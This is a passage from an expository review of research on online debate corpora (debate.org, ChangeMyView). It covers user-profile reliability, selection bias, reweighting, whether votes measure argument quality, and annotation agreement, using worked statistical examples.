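| Religion | 4,540 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 5,815 | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Science | 1,771 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Entertainment | 1,172 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Sports | 654 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Cars | 51 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 56.3 | 56.4 |

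Overall, demographics and earlier stances were about equally useful, and using both added little. Demographics helped most with religion and politics. For sports and entertainment, earlier stances helped more, and adding demographics lowered the score slightly. Malone and colleagues suggest that beliefs about religion and politics are closely tied to social identity, while tastes in sport depend more on personal experience.

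"Demographics" here included declared political and religious ideology as well as age, income and education. If a model's input includes the fact that a user is an atheist, it already contains the user's answer to "There is a god", or something very close to it. The high score for religion therefore doesn't show that age and income predict religious beliefs. Testing that would require removing the two ideology fields and rerunning the models.

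The results for the smallest categories are imprecise. For the 51 statements about cars, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was about seven points. Malone and colleagues also found that models did not improve steadily as they received a larger number of earlier stances, and most did worse with more than 50. Too much irrelevant material may have lowered their accuracy, as with the long Reddit histories.

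The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 63.5 with both kinds of information, and a majority vote among all nine models scored 61.7. Without a human comparison, we don't know whether these scores are poor or close to what the information allows. The models were small, and larger ones may make better use of the same profiles. Rescala and colleagues gave voters' traits to GPT-4 and other models, but used them to predict individual votes on debates.

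Some of the errors are probably in the data. Malone and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded stance may not be what the user believed. Debaters are one likely source of such errors, since people sometimes defend a position for practice.

### How far to trust a profile

Durmus states in the dissertation that the research assumes profiles are accurate, and also that debate.org had no way to check them. Different kinds of inaccuracy could affect the results in different ways.

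Missing answers are the most common problem with user traits. According to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), only 3,511 of 42,906 debaters had identified themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Careless encoding can turn such gaps into false information. If two people's fields both contain "Not Saying", a program that compares them may record a match, even though neither answer is known. If one field is empty, an indicator of 0 makes the pair look as if they differ. Separate indicators for a match, a mismatch and an unknown are safer.

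Cosine similarity has a related problem if researchers code skipped issues as zeros. Suppose a voter answered all 48 issues and a debater answered 12, and they agree on all 12. Their similarity is 12 / √(48 × 12), or 0.5. Dividing the number of agreements by the number of issues both answered would give 1, but researchers should then also record how many issues both answered, because agreement on two issues is weaker evidence of similarity than agreement on 40.

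Dropping incomplete profiles avoids these problems but leaves a small sample. The dissertation counts 2,603 conservatives and 1,900 liberals on the site, but the 2018 analysis of big issues, which used a somewhat smaller version of the corpus, could include only 740 users from these two groups.

Joke answers and lies are harder to find. If they are random, they make traits look less useful than they are. If a tenth of the voters in Task 2 had picked the opposite of their real ideology for fun, 88 percent of voters would have to side with their real ideology for 80.4 percent to side with their declared one, since 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 12 = 80.4. One possible check is to repeat the analysis without the profiles whose answers on the big issues contradict their stated ideology. Some of these profiles will belong to sincere people with unusual views, so the check can test whether the results are robust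 but can't reliably identify who was joking.

The date of a profile matters more, because a trait can seem to predict a vote that came before it. The corpus stores each profile as it was when the researchers copied it, which may be years after the vote. Suppose a Christian read several debates in 2010, became an atheist as a result and later changed their profile. The data would show atheist debaters persuading an atheist, and the shared belief would seem to explain the persuasion that produced it. Task 1 is especially vulnerable to this because it includes only people who changed their minds.

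Debate.org profiles showed when the user had last updated them. The example in the dissertation reads "5 Months Ago", so one would need to know when the page was copied to work out the date. If a user voted after their last update, their profile had the same content then as it has in the corpus. Comparing these votes with the rest would show whether later edits inflate the results, but it would not identify users who changed their beliefs without updating their profile.

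Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so a shared ideology can affect a vote in two ways. A liberal might prefer a liberal's case because it starts from values they share, or might give that debater the points because they saw "Liberal" on the profile. The dissertation describes its findings on prior beliefs as correlational. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same debates to new readers with known ideologies and showing the profiles to only half of them. If sharing a debater's ideology predicted votes equally well in both groups, the profile labels would not explain the link.

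## Who takes part, who votes and who is left out

To count in a study based on DDO, a person had to join the debating website and vote on a debate. Studies of traits also need the voter's profile, and most studies then discard debates or voters that don't meet their criteria. If the people lost at each step differ from those who remain, conclusions about people in general will be wrong, an error called selection bias.

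| Group of users | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in February 2022 | 53,039 | *PAKT* |
| Debated or voted, in the DDO copy | 45,348 | Durmus and Cardie |
| At least one usable statement of belief | 40,280 | Malone and colleagues |
| Five or more statements | 5,775 | Malone and colleagues |
| Atheists and Christians who never chose "not saying" on a big issue | 1,501 | Durmus and Cardie |
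| Conservatives and liberals who never did so | 740 | Durmus and Cardie |

The last two rows come from an earlier version of the corpus with 36,294 users.

### Joining the site

Debate.org attracted people who enjoyed arguing with strangers in written English. Lee and colleagues describe the data as primarily American, and Rescala and colleagues expect the site's users to differ from the US population and even more from the world's. This makes the data less reliable for estimating public opinion or how an average person responds to an argument.

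Religion shows the skew most clearly. The table includes 1,501 atheists and Christians, of whom about 790 (52.70 percent) were Christians and 710 were atheists. In American surveys from the mid-2010s, around 70 percent of adults were Christians and around 3 percent called themselves atheists, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Part of the difference may be due to how Christians were counted. The profile menu, which *PAKT* reproduces, had separate entries for denominations such as "Christian - Catholic", and a program that looked only for "Christian" would miss users who chose those entries. But even three times as many Christians as the table shows would give a ratio of little more than 3 to 1.

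The political balance is harder to establish. In Durmus's dissertation, conservatives outnumber liberals on the site, but Elbouanani and colleagues classify 42.1 percent of debaters on politics and economics as Left, 28.5 percent as Right and 2.7 percent as Radical Right. Both can be correct, because Elbouanani and colleagues relied mainly on users' answers on the big issues, not on the labels users gave themselves. For each issue, they treated the answer more common among liberals than among conservatives as left-leaning. If 90 percent of liberals and 60 percent of conservatives supported medical marijuana, support would count as left-leaning even though most conservatives shared it, and the whole site would appear further to the left.

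*PAKT* groups the labels differently again, putting libertarians and socialists on the left and moderates and progressives on the right. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a share of "left-wing users" unless they know which labels were counted as left-wing.

Published studies contain much less information about users' age, gender and country. Researchers can calculate the share of users in each group from users.json, keeping blank fields and "Not Saying" as separate categories. The results will describe the users who disclosed the trait, who may differ from those who did not.

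### Opening a debate

DDO has no record of people who read debates without ever debating or voting. Lee and colleagues count 42,906 debaters. If all of them have an entry in the user file, at most 2,442 of its 45,348 users voted without ever debating. DDO therefore provides little evidence about people who came only to read and judge, which most weakens findings about what persuades a casual reader.

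Readers also chose which debates to open. *PAKT* found that, on the site's yes-or-no questions, the users it classed as left-wing and right-wing took part in each category of topic at rates that differed by at most about three percentage points. This suggests that politics had little effect on which topics users chose. But on one of the questions, whether to ban animal hunting, users' answers reflected the site's friendship network. If friends were also more likely to read each other's debates, a debater who defended a sincere view would have faced a sympathetic audience, making it harder to learn how the argument fares with readers who disagree. A debater's reputation may also have attracted some readers and put off others.

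The debaters' own choices also leave gaps. Elbouanani and colleagues sorted speakers by five political orientations, three levels of apparent expertise and three styles of argument. Only 35 of the 45 possible combinations occur in the debates, and 12 have fewer than 30 messages. Expert messages make up 3.1 percent of the sample, while 88.9 percent of messages rely on facts and reasoning. Statistical adjustment can reduce such imbalances, but Elbouanani and colleagues point out that it cannot show how the same argument would have fared coming from an otherwise identical person with different politics.

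### Deciding to vote

Voting took effort, and readers who had changed their minds may have had more reason to do it. If 60 of the 1,000 readers of a hypothetical debate changed their minds, they could therefore make up more than 6% of its voters.

| Readers | Number | Share who vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Did not | 940 | 5% | 47 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 71 |

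In the archive, 24 of 71 voters (34 percent) changed their minds, but the true figure among readers is 6 percent. Researchers cannot measure this error for a real debate on DDO, because DDO has no record of the readers who did not vote.

Suppose 50 of the 60 moved towards Pro and 10 towards Con. If 40 percent of each group votes, the archive will contain 20 who moved towards Pro and 4 towards Con. Pro's share is then 83 percent, the same as among all 60. The archive exaggerates how often people change their minds, but it shows the correct split between Pro and Con among those who do.

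Now suppose that those who moved towards Pro vote at 20 percent and those who moved towards Con at 80 percent. The archive will contain 10 of the first group and 8 of the second, and Pro's share falls from 83 to 56 percent. The general rule is

recorded odds = true odds × (voting rate of group 1 / voting rate of group 2)

Here the true odds are 5 to 1 in Pro's favour, but people who moved towards Pro voted a quarter as often as those who moved towards Con, so the recorded odds are 1.25 to 1. If people who moved towards Con had voted more than five times as often as those who moved towards Pro, Con would have appeared to be the more persuasive side.

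Task 1 of the 2018 study analyses only voters who changed their minds. It therefore makes no claim about how often people change, but its results can still be distorted if some readers who changed were more likely to vote than others. In religious debates, Durmus and Cardie could predict which debater had moved a voter with 65.37 percent accuracy from shared religion alone. Differences in voting rates could produce a similar figure even if religion had no effect. In that case, of 100 readers who changed, 50 might move towards the debater who shared their religion and 50 towards the other. If 30 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second voted, the archive would contain 15 and 8 of them, and shared religion would appear to predict 65 percent of the changes.

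There is no evidence that voting rates differed in this way, but a gap of less than two to one would be enough. Such a gap could arise, for example, if people were reluctant to admit in public that the other side's debater was right.

### How much comes from a few users

Some participants were much more active than others. In the data that Malone and colleagues used, 40,280 users averaged 4.77 belief statements each, with a standard deviation of 21.90. Only 5,775 users, or 14 percent, had five or more, and they supplied at least 62 percent of the 192,307 statements.

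The standard deviation also reveals whose statements a researcher will usually be looking at. The author of a randomly chosen statement has, on average,

mean + variance / mean = 4.77 + 21.90² / 4.77 ≈ 105

statements in the data. So the average user made about five statements, but the average statement comes from someone who made about a hundred. A claim about "users" based on all the statements mostly describes this active minority.

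Lee and colleagues, who first processed the data, counted each debater's own side as a statement along with the votes, so many of the statements are not votes. Their 65,861 debates had two debaters each, which would account for 131,722 statements, or about 68 percent of the total. Conclusions about what the site's voters believed would therefore rest largely on the sides that debaters chose to defend.

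One remedy is to limit each person's contribution. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with at most 100 debates per user and found similar results. They also tested their model only on people absent from its training data, which reduced the number of test users from about 10,000 to 1,392. The macro F1 score was 0.566 in that test and 0.599 in another that excluded political debates. The findings therefore don't seem to depend on a single group of users or a single topic.

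Lee and colleagues predicted people's beliefs more accurately when those people had longer voting records. People with longer records also account for more of the statements, so an average over all statements will be higher than the accuracy to expect for a typical user. The average per user is therefore worth reporting too.

Having many statements from the same person also affects the margin of error. Malone and colleagues estimated their margin of error by resampling individual statements, which treats 100 statements by one person as 100 independent observations. For a randomly chosen test statement, the person who wrote it had about 30 statements in the test set. If a model's successes on the same person's statements have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, and the margins should be about 1.6 times as wide. Resampling whole users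 instead of statements accounts for this correlation.

### Filling in a profile and passing the filters

Studies of user traits leave out people who kept their traits private. Durmus and Cardie's analysis of the big issues covered only 2 percent of users for politics and 4 percent for religion. *PAKT* has 409 answers to the question about animal hunting, but only 17 of the people who wrote them gave usable information about their ideology.

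A looser rule keeps more people in the sample but with less information about them. Rescala and colleagues accepted voters with up to five missing demographic values. If that rule refers to the eight fields they list, from birthday to religious ideology, a voter needed to fill in only three.

Blank profile fields are most likely to distort estimates of how strongly a trait predicts a vote, because people who display a political label may take it more seriously than those who leave the field blank. Suppose that 90 percent of committed partisans vote for the debater who shares their ideology, but only 60 percent of mild partisans do. If committed partisans are 30 percent of all voters but 70 percent of those with a completed profile, a study that uses only completed profiles will put the overall rate at 81 percent instead of the true 69 percent.

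Researchers can partly test whether voters with profiles differ from those without by comparing behavior that DDO records for both groups, such as how often they change stance or vote for the eventual winner. Large differences would suggest that findings about voters with profiles may not apply to the rest. Small differences would be only mildly reassuring, because the two groups could still respond differently to a debater's politics.

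The last step is the researcher's own filtering. Rules about length, forfeits and numbers of votes mostly remove debates, but some remove people. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* models only frequent voters, who may have learned what the site's community expected of a good argument. This excludes anyone who voted once, perhaps because a single debate changed their mind. Unlike the people left out at earlier steps, these voters are still in the files, so researchers can check whether they voted differently.

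### The volunteers on ChangeMyView

CMV selects people even more openly, because posters ask others to challenge them and must be willing to change their view. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) note that its users select themselves for good-faith debate and fluent English, and that polarising political topics and non-Western issues are under-represented. They found that replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta, while replies that challenged the poster's assumptions or deflected attention were less likely to. This is useful evidence about people who have invited criticism on a forum with strict civility rules, but an audience that never asked for a debate might respond differently.

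CMV users also differ from other Reddit users with similar habits. In *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, Efstratiou (2024) studied members of four political forums, two on the left and two on the right, between 2016 and 2019. He matched members who had posted or commented on CMV at least once with members who had not, based on how much they wrote, where they wrote and when they started. He scored the news sources they linked to from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right).

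| Forum | CMV participants | Matched members |
|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| r/Conservative | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| r/SandersForPresident | −0.73 | −0.78 |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | −0.79 | −0.84 |

The CMV participants shared less partisan sources in all four forums, although the difference on the left was tiny. They also wrote in a less hostile and more advanced style. Someone who used CMV to estimate how easily members of r/The_Donald change their minds would therefore be studying its less partisan members. Most of these participants may have been challengers rather than posters, so the comparison may better describe people who try to persuade on CMV than people who get persuaded.

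Challengers also choose whom to answer. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as achievement or concern for others, each writer expressed. Successful challengers tended to share more of the poster's values from the start, and the values the two expressed also became more alike during the conversation. Some apparent skill may therefore be a good choice of whom to answer. Part of the analysis used only posts with both a successful and an unsuccessful conversation. This helps explain why one challenger succeeded where another failed, but it excludes every poster whom nobody persuaded.

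CMV has no profile fields for demographic traits, so researchers may look for what people disclose in their comments, such as "as a woman" or "I'm a teacher". People tend to mention a trait when they think it is relevant or will add weight to their argument. Women who state their gender in a discussion of abortion are therefore not a random sample of female users, and the users who state nothing also include women. If comments with a disclosure earn more deltas, the cause could be the trait, the decision to mention it or the topics on which people do so. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know the traits of users who did not disclose them.

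### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting corrects a sample whose groups are in the wrong proportions. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so members of over-represented groups count for less.

Suppose an argument convinces 60 percent of the Christians in DDO and 20 percent of the atheists. With 52.7 percent Christians in the sample, it convinces 41 percent overall. If the sample were reweighted to match the ratio of Christians to atheists among Americans, 70 to 3, the same rates would give 58 percent. This reweighting is sound if the Christians who joined debate.org respond to the argument as other Christians do. They may not, because they chose to spend their free time debating, often with atheists, and weighting by religion can't correct for such a difference.

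Weights also cannot create people who are missing. If nobody over 70 voted, no weight will show how that age group would have responded. If a few did, the estimate becomes less precise. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, is approximately

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 20 of 1,000 voters are over 60, in a country where that group is a fifth of the population, weighting the sample to match the population by age gives each of them a weight of 10 and everyone else about 0.82. The effective sample size drops from 1,000 to 377, and those 20 people account for a fifth of the total weight.

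Demographic weighting also doesn't correct for people voting because their mind had changed. In the debate with 1,000 readers, one could recover the true size of each group by dividing its number of voters by its voting rate, which gives 24/0.4 = 60 and 47/0.05 = 940. For DDO those rates are unknown. Researchers could estimate them for today's readers by showing debates to new participants, asking all of them for their stance and letting them choose whether to vote. Without such data, researchers can at least report how unequal the voting rates would have to be to overturn a finding, as with the ratio of five to one in the example.

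### When a biased sample is good enough

Some uses of DDO do not require a representative sample, such as comparing how well two language models predict the same votes. The voters are unusual, but they are the same for both models, so the model with the higher score is better at predicting those votes. It would not be fair to compare one model's score on DDO with another's on CMV.

The ranking of models may still not apply to other people. Suppose that model A correctly predicts 70 percent of atheists' votes and 60 percent of Christians', while model B predicts 60 and 68 percent. On a sample that is 52.7 percent Christian and the rest atheist, A is more accurate, by 64.7 percent to 64.2. If the two groups are weighted by their shares of the US population, B leads by 67.7 percent to 60.4.

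Reporting scores for each group would reveal such a reversal. Lee and colleagues did this for their own model and found no significant difference in accuracy between Democrats and Republicans, men and women, or Christians and atheists. If a model is equally accurate across these groups, its overall score doesn't depend on their proportions. But the test covers only users who disclosed these traits, and other models have to be tested separately.

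## Whether a winning vote measures the quality of an argument

A model that predicts debate winners well may have learned to recognise good arguments, or it may have learned only what debate.org's voters liked. To tell the two apart, researchers need a definition of a good argument that does not depend on the vote.

### Cogent, reasonable and effective arguments

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, reviewed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorted the qualities they describe under three headings.

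| Quality | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cogency | Acceptable premises that bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to accept it |
| Reasonableness | A contribution to resolving the issue that the audience can accept, including answers to the objections one would expect |
| Effectiveness | An audience that comes to share the author's stance, or holds it more firmly than before |

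One of their examples is an argument against the death penalty on the grounds that everyone, including a murderer, has a right to life, and an execution violates it. The conclusion follows, so the argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable. It may still have no effect on a reader who is angry about a particular murder and thinks the killer has given up that right. It also does little to resolve the disagreement, because it does not answer that objection.

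Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson, who study persuasion, asserted in 1995 that there was neither a general idea of what argument quality is nor a clear definition of its parts. Wachsmuth and colleagues thought this was still true in 2017. One persistent problem is circularity. If a researcher calls an argument good because most readers find it convincing, "good arguments persuade" is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. The claim is testable only if someone judges the quality of the arguments without knowing how readers responded. Likewise, a study of a debate corpus that uses the winner label to measure quality cannot test whether better arguments win debates.

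The convincingness vote is the closest measure of effectiveness, though an imprecise one. Under the definition above, an argument can be effective by strengthening a view that readers already held, so a vote from a long-standing supporter might count. But the ballot doesn't record how firmly voters hold their views, so a supporter's vote could mean that the debate strengthened their belief, or only that they backed their own side.

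A vote is evidence that an argument is cogent only if voters checked its premises and reasoning. A vote for reliable sources is weaker evidence of this than it may seem, because a debater can cite an excellent source that does not support the claim.

Of the aspects of argument quality, votes measure reasonableness least well, because the ballot compares the two debaters. If they answer each other's objections, concede some points and narrow the disagreement, both have argued reasonably. Voters can still only prefer one of them or mark a tie, so the votes could be the same as for two debaters who ignore each other.

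### Do voters judge each quality separately?

If voters marked arguments, sources, conduct and spelling independently, researchers could learn a lot from the ballot about why a debater won. Durmus and Cardie found that the mark for arguments correlated most strongly with both total points and converted voters.

The site's weighting alone could produce much of the correlation with total points. Suppose the four marks were independent and varied equally. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the mark for arguments would still have a correlation with the total of

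3 / √(3² + 2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 0.77

compared with 0.52 for sources and 0.26 for conduct or spelling. The correlation with converted voters has no such built-in component, so it is better evidence that the arguments mattered. Even so, the same people supplied both answers.

Correlations among the marks have two possible explanations. Good debaters may do most things well, since someone who prepares a careful case probably also checks the sources and the spelling. Or voters may pick a favourite and give that debater higher marks on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

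DDO contains enough information to test its votes for a halo effect. Spelling is the easiest mark to check because software can count the errors. If two debaters made equally few errors, a careful voter should mark a tie. A halo effect would lead voters to give the point instead to the debater whose arguments they preferred, or whose side they agreed with before the debate.

Another test compares different voters on the same debate. Suppose one voter's marks for conduct and arguments favour the same debater 80 percent of the time, but one voter's conduct mark and another voter's arguments mark do so only 55 percent of the time. A debater who was better at both should impress both voters, so the gap suggests a halo effect. Differences in voters' standards would also produce some of the gap, so researchers should first check how often two voters agree about arguments alone.

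Experts who score each quality separately face the same difficulty. Three of them scored 304 short arguments from debate websites for Wachsmuth and colleagues. The average correlation was 0.81 between their scores for cogency and effectiveness, and 0.75 between those for effectiveness and reasonableness. Perhaps cogent arguments tend to persuade, or perhaps experts who found an argument persuasive scored its logic more generously. The experts did not simply give each argument the same score on every quality, since the correlation between clarity and effectiveness was only 0.35.

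### Other reasons a debater might win

Luu, Tan and Smith, in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, found that most debate.org voters kept their initial stance and tended to vote for the side they already agreed with. They therefore counted a convincingness vote only if the voter had disagreed with that debater before the debate. This rule excludes votes from existing supporters but still includes votes from people who thought the other side argued better and kept their own view. Like a count of converted voters, it favours the less popular side.

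Winners also tend to write more. Luu and colleagues found this on debate.org, and Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát (2023), in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, found it on CMV. They compared challengers who earned a delta with unsuccessful challengers who had used similar vocabulary in the same discussion. The successful challengers wrote 441 words on average, and the others 305. The extra words may contain extra arguments, which would make length part of how the better case won, or they may just impress readers who skim.

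Winning also depends on speaking order, or on something that goes with it. In the debates that Luu and colleagues analysed, the user who accepted a challenge won nearly 59 percent of the time. Debate.org users often discussed this advantage and offered two explanations. The user who accepted usually had the last word, and could choose which opponents to face. Debates in which that user waived the final round could help separate these explanations. If the advantage disappears there, the last word probably caused it. A model could predict the winners of these debates with nearly 59 percent accuracy by identifying who issued the challenge and always picking the other user.

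### Skill or reputation?

A debater's record is harder to interpret, because it could reflect both how well they argue and what voters think of them. Luu and colleagues measured records with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. If debaters A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A debater rated 1,900 has a 36 percent chance of beating one rated 2,000. After each debate, the winner gains 32 points multiplied by the probability that they would lose, and the loser drops by the same amount. The weaker debater would gain about 20 points for a win, and the stronger one about 12.

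The study then predicted winners without using the text of the debate itself. Besides Elo ratings, it used a profile of each debater's writing in earlier debates, with the most weight on recent ones. The profile included length, links, questions and emotional words. It did at least as well alone as Elo did alone. Together, they predicted winners almost as well as a model that counted the same features in the debate itself.

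Past debates contain nearly as much of this information as the current one. Skill would explain that, since a good writer tends to write well every time. Reputation could also explain it, because voters could look up a debater's record and regular voters might remember earlier debates. Under either explanation, the text could still matter a lot, since counts of words and links capture so little of it.

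Luu and colleagues also argue that debaters improve with practice. They counted upsets, meaning debates won by someone with less than a 45 percent chance according to users' final ratings. Upsets were more common in the first fifth of users' debating careers than in the last, which suggests that final ratings describe early skill poorly. But recent results affect an Elo rating more than old ones do, so final ratings would fit late debates somewhat better even if nobody had improved.

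Their second piece of evidence has a similar weakness. The 100 best debaters wrote longer rounds and used more links over time, while the 100 worst did not. But the model that ranked the debaters used these same features and gave recent debates the most weight, so users who had come to write longer rounds with more links were more likely to rank among the best.

Dambanemuya and colleagues studied who replied to whom on CMV. Just before winning a delta, successful challengers had written more replies per reply received than unsuccessful ones. Adding this ratio to language features improved the best model's predictions by about 8 percent. After the delta, the total number of replies winners had received rose by about 2.2 more than unsuccessful challengers' total did. Success therefore attracts attention, so a researcher who counted replies at the end of a discussion could easily conclude that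 attention had caused the success.

### Why a feature that predicts wins may not cause them

Studies of persuasive language often end with advice. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* found that personal testimony was more common on the side with more convincingness votes, and that proposals for action were more common on the other side. It concludes that backing up claims with personal experience is an effective strategy. But people with relevant experience may also know more about the subject. A nurse debating hospital funding could win because of that knowledge, in which case adding an anecdote would not help an opponent who lacks it.

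The testimony feature may also count sentences that aren't testimony. The labels from the program that sorted sentences into types matched those of at least one of two human annotators for only about 64 percent of sentences. In one sentence that the program wrongly labelled as testimony, a debater thanked the opponent for an insight and then accused them of missing the point. If the program made this mistake often, some of the apparent benefit of testimony could come from rebuttal.

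Research on storytelling shows how much results can depend on measurement. Two earlier studies of CMV found little connection between telling a story and winning a delta. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) scored 963,253 comments for how closely they resembled stories and found a clear connection. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 57 percent higher odds of a delta, after controlling for length and for differences between authors and between posters. For a typical comment, this corresponds to an increase in the chance of a delta from about 0.35 to 0.55 percent.

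Nabhani and colleagues found that the link between surprise and deltas reversed depending on how they measured surprise. More surprise on a scale was associated with 11 percent lower odds of a delta, but the presence of any surprise in a comment was associated with 51 percent higher odds.

This comparison also includes many comments that nobody would expect to earn a delta, such as short questions and asides. Half of the comments in the corpus have 59 words or fewer. Serious attempts to change someone's mind probably contain stories more often than asides do, so the score may partly measure whether a comment was a serious attempt. Comparing only direct challenges to the poster would reduce this problem.

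Using a language model as the annotator can also bias the labels. Freeborn and colleagues used language models both to identify strategies in CMV comments and to predict which comments succeeded, and they warn that assumptions built into the models could shape both the labels and the predictions. A model that associates empathy with persuasion might label a reply empathetic because it looks persuasive. The label would then seem to help predict success, even if actual empathy had no effect.

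### Designs that come closer to causes

Matched replies, like those of Tan and colleagues, can still differ in anything the researchers did not match on, such as length or knowledge of the subject. Matching can also hide what researchers want to study. If a reply succeeds because of its wording, pairing it with the most similarly worded reply that failed hides some of the reason.

Another approach is to use an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. To study reputation on CMV, Emaad Manzoor and colleagues used the competition that challengers had faced in past discussions as their instrument. Someone who often happened to enter crowded discussions will have won fewer deltas, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their latest argument. The researchers concluded that a better reputation makes challengers more persuasive, beyond the effect of what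 they write.

Suppose, for example, that challengers who faced little competition average 20 past deltas and now succeed 5 percent of the time, while those who faced a lot average 10 deltas and succeed 4 percent of the time. The estimated effect is (5 − 4) / (20 − 10), or 0.1 percentage points per delta. This estimate would be too high if people who avoid crowded discussions are also better at choosing whom to answer, because that skill would help them regardless of their reputation.

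The most direct test is to change one feature of an argument and show each version to different people. A researcher could take an argument with a personal story, write a version of the same length that makes the same point with a statistic, and randomly assign readers to one or the other. Prior agreement would then be about equal in the two groups, and neither group would know anything about the author.

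Such experiments need many readers. If one version convinces 50 percent of people and the other 55 percent, a study needs about 1,560 readers per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It also needs many different arguments, since one story may be unusually good. Even a careful rewrite can change more than the type of evidence, because a story is often more vivid and easier to read than a statistic.

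### Separating strong topics from good style

Some positions have stronger arguments available to them than others. In a death penalty debate, the risk of executing an innocent person helps the abolitionists however they phrase it. Wang and colleagues built a model of the Intelligence Squared debates that treats this kind of advantage separately from style.

They used a program that groups sentences by vocabulary to divide each debate into topics, about 14 on average. Their model treated every topic as either strong or weak for each side. They had no labels for strength, so they trained the model to find strengths and style weights that together explained who had won. It learned, for example, that speakers on strong topics said "we" more often and used more negative language, while those on weak topics said "you" more often. The model could then use these patterns to estimate the strength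 of topics in debates on new subjects.

The model predicted 73.7 percent of winners, compared with 66.1 percent for a standard model with the same language features and 58.5 percent for one that used only applause and laughter. The gain over the standard model amounts to nine of the 118 debates. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 73.7 percent across eight versions with different starting assumptions about which topics were strong, so the smallest gain was two debates. The differences between these versions were not statistically significant, but reporting the best one probably overstates the benefit.

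Human ratings provide better evidence that content matters. Three annotators read the arguments on each topic from 20 debates without knowing who had won. They rated 44.4 percent of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30.1 percent of the losers'. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but all three found more strong topics on the winning side.

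The annotators read the speakers' own words, so a good speaker may have made a topic seem stronger. "Strong" here also means persuasive, not cogent. For example, Wang and colleagues say that the topic of a murder's gory details might help supporters of the death penalty, though such details do little to show that execution is right.

Winners also seem to have been better at steering the debate. According to the model, 61.4 percent of their topic changes were to topics that were strong for them, compared with 53.6 percent for losers. However, the model estimated topic strength using all the debates, including their results, so some of this difference could come from the model fitting the outcomes.

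### Labels that researchers made for the purpose

Researchers can ask people to judge arguments under controlled conditions instead of interpreting old votes. In 2016, Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych showed crowdworkers two short arguments for the same side of an issue and asked which was more convincing. A reader's prior agreement therefore favoured neither argument, which is a major advantage over debate.org, where every vote is a choice between opposing sides. Wachsmuth and colleagues nevertheless consider these judgements a measure of effectiveness, because they depend on what the crowdworkers found convincing.

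IBM researchers later published a larger collection of about 30,000 short arguments. They asked annotators whether each argument would be suitable for a speech on its topic, regardless of the annotator's own opinion. This question discourages annotators from favoring their own side. It also changes what quality means, since an argument that works in a speech may not hold up against a reply.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used longer texts from another IBM project, which built a system to debate people. Its benchmark has 631 opening speeches, 152 by expert human debaters and the rest by various automatic methods. Fifteen annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The original project also included deliberately poor speeches to catch careless annotators.

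| Labels | What people judged | Question | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org votes | Whole debates | Who made the more convincing arguments? | About 2.5 voters per debate |
| Habernal and Gurevych | Pairs of short arguments on the same side | Which is more convincing? | Crowdworkers |
| Wachsmuth and colleagues | 320 short arguments | How good is it on each of 15 qualities? | Three experts |
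| IBM's rated arguments | About 30,000 short arguments | Would it suit a speech? | Crowdworkers |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | 631 opening speeches | Is it a good opening speech? | 15 annotators per speech |

Sternlicht and colleagues argue that a winner label is too coarse for judging models, since it does not rate each speaker separately. They acknowledge a related limitation in their own score, which combines style, relevance, accuracy and strength of argument. A well-written but wrong speech could therefore get the same 3 as a clumsy but sound one.

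Annotators disagree even when they label argument quality directly. In a trial run for the study with 15 qualities, agreement among seven annotators reached an alpha of at most 0.22 on any quality. After the researchers improved the guidelines, the two of the three final experts who agreed most reached 0.51 for overall quality, 0.44 for cogency, 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.26 for emotional appeal. At least two of the three experts gave the same overall score to 94.4 percent of the texts, but with three possible scores, random choices would produce a match 78 percent of the time. All three agreed on 44.1 percent of the texts, compared with 11 percent expected by chance.

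Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement on the speeches with a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. They used only pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, and warn that the results are noisy even with 50. They therefore also compared models with the average of all 15 ratings.

Averaging is the main advantage of having so many annotators. If two individual ratings have a correlation of r, the average of k ratings has an expected correlation with the average of k others of

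kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an r of 0.3, two averages of 15 ratings each would correlate at 0.87. With 2.5 ratings each, about the number of votes on a typical debate.org debate, they would correlate at 0.52. A small set of speeches with many ratings each can therefore be a better test of a model than a much larger set of debates with two or three votes each.

### The case for votes

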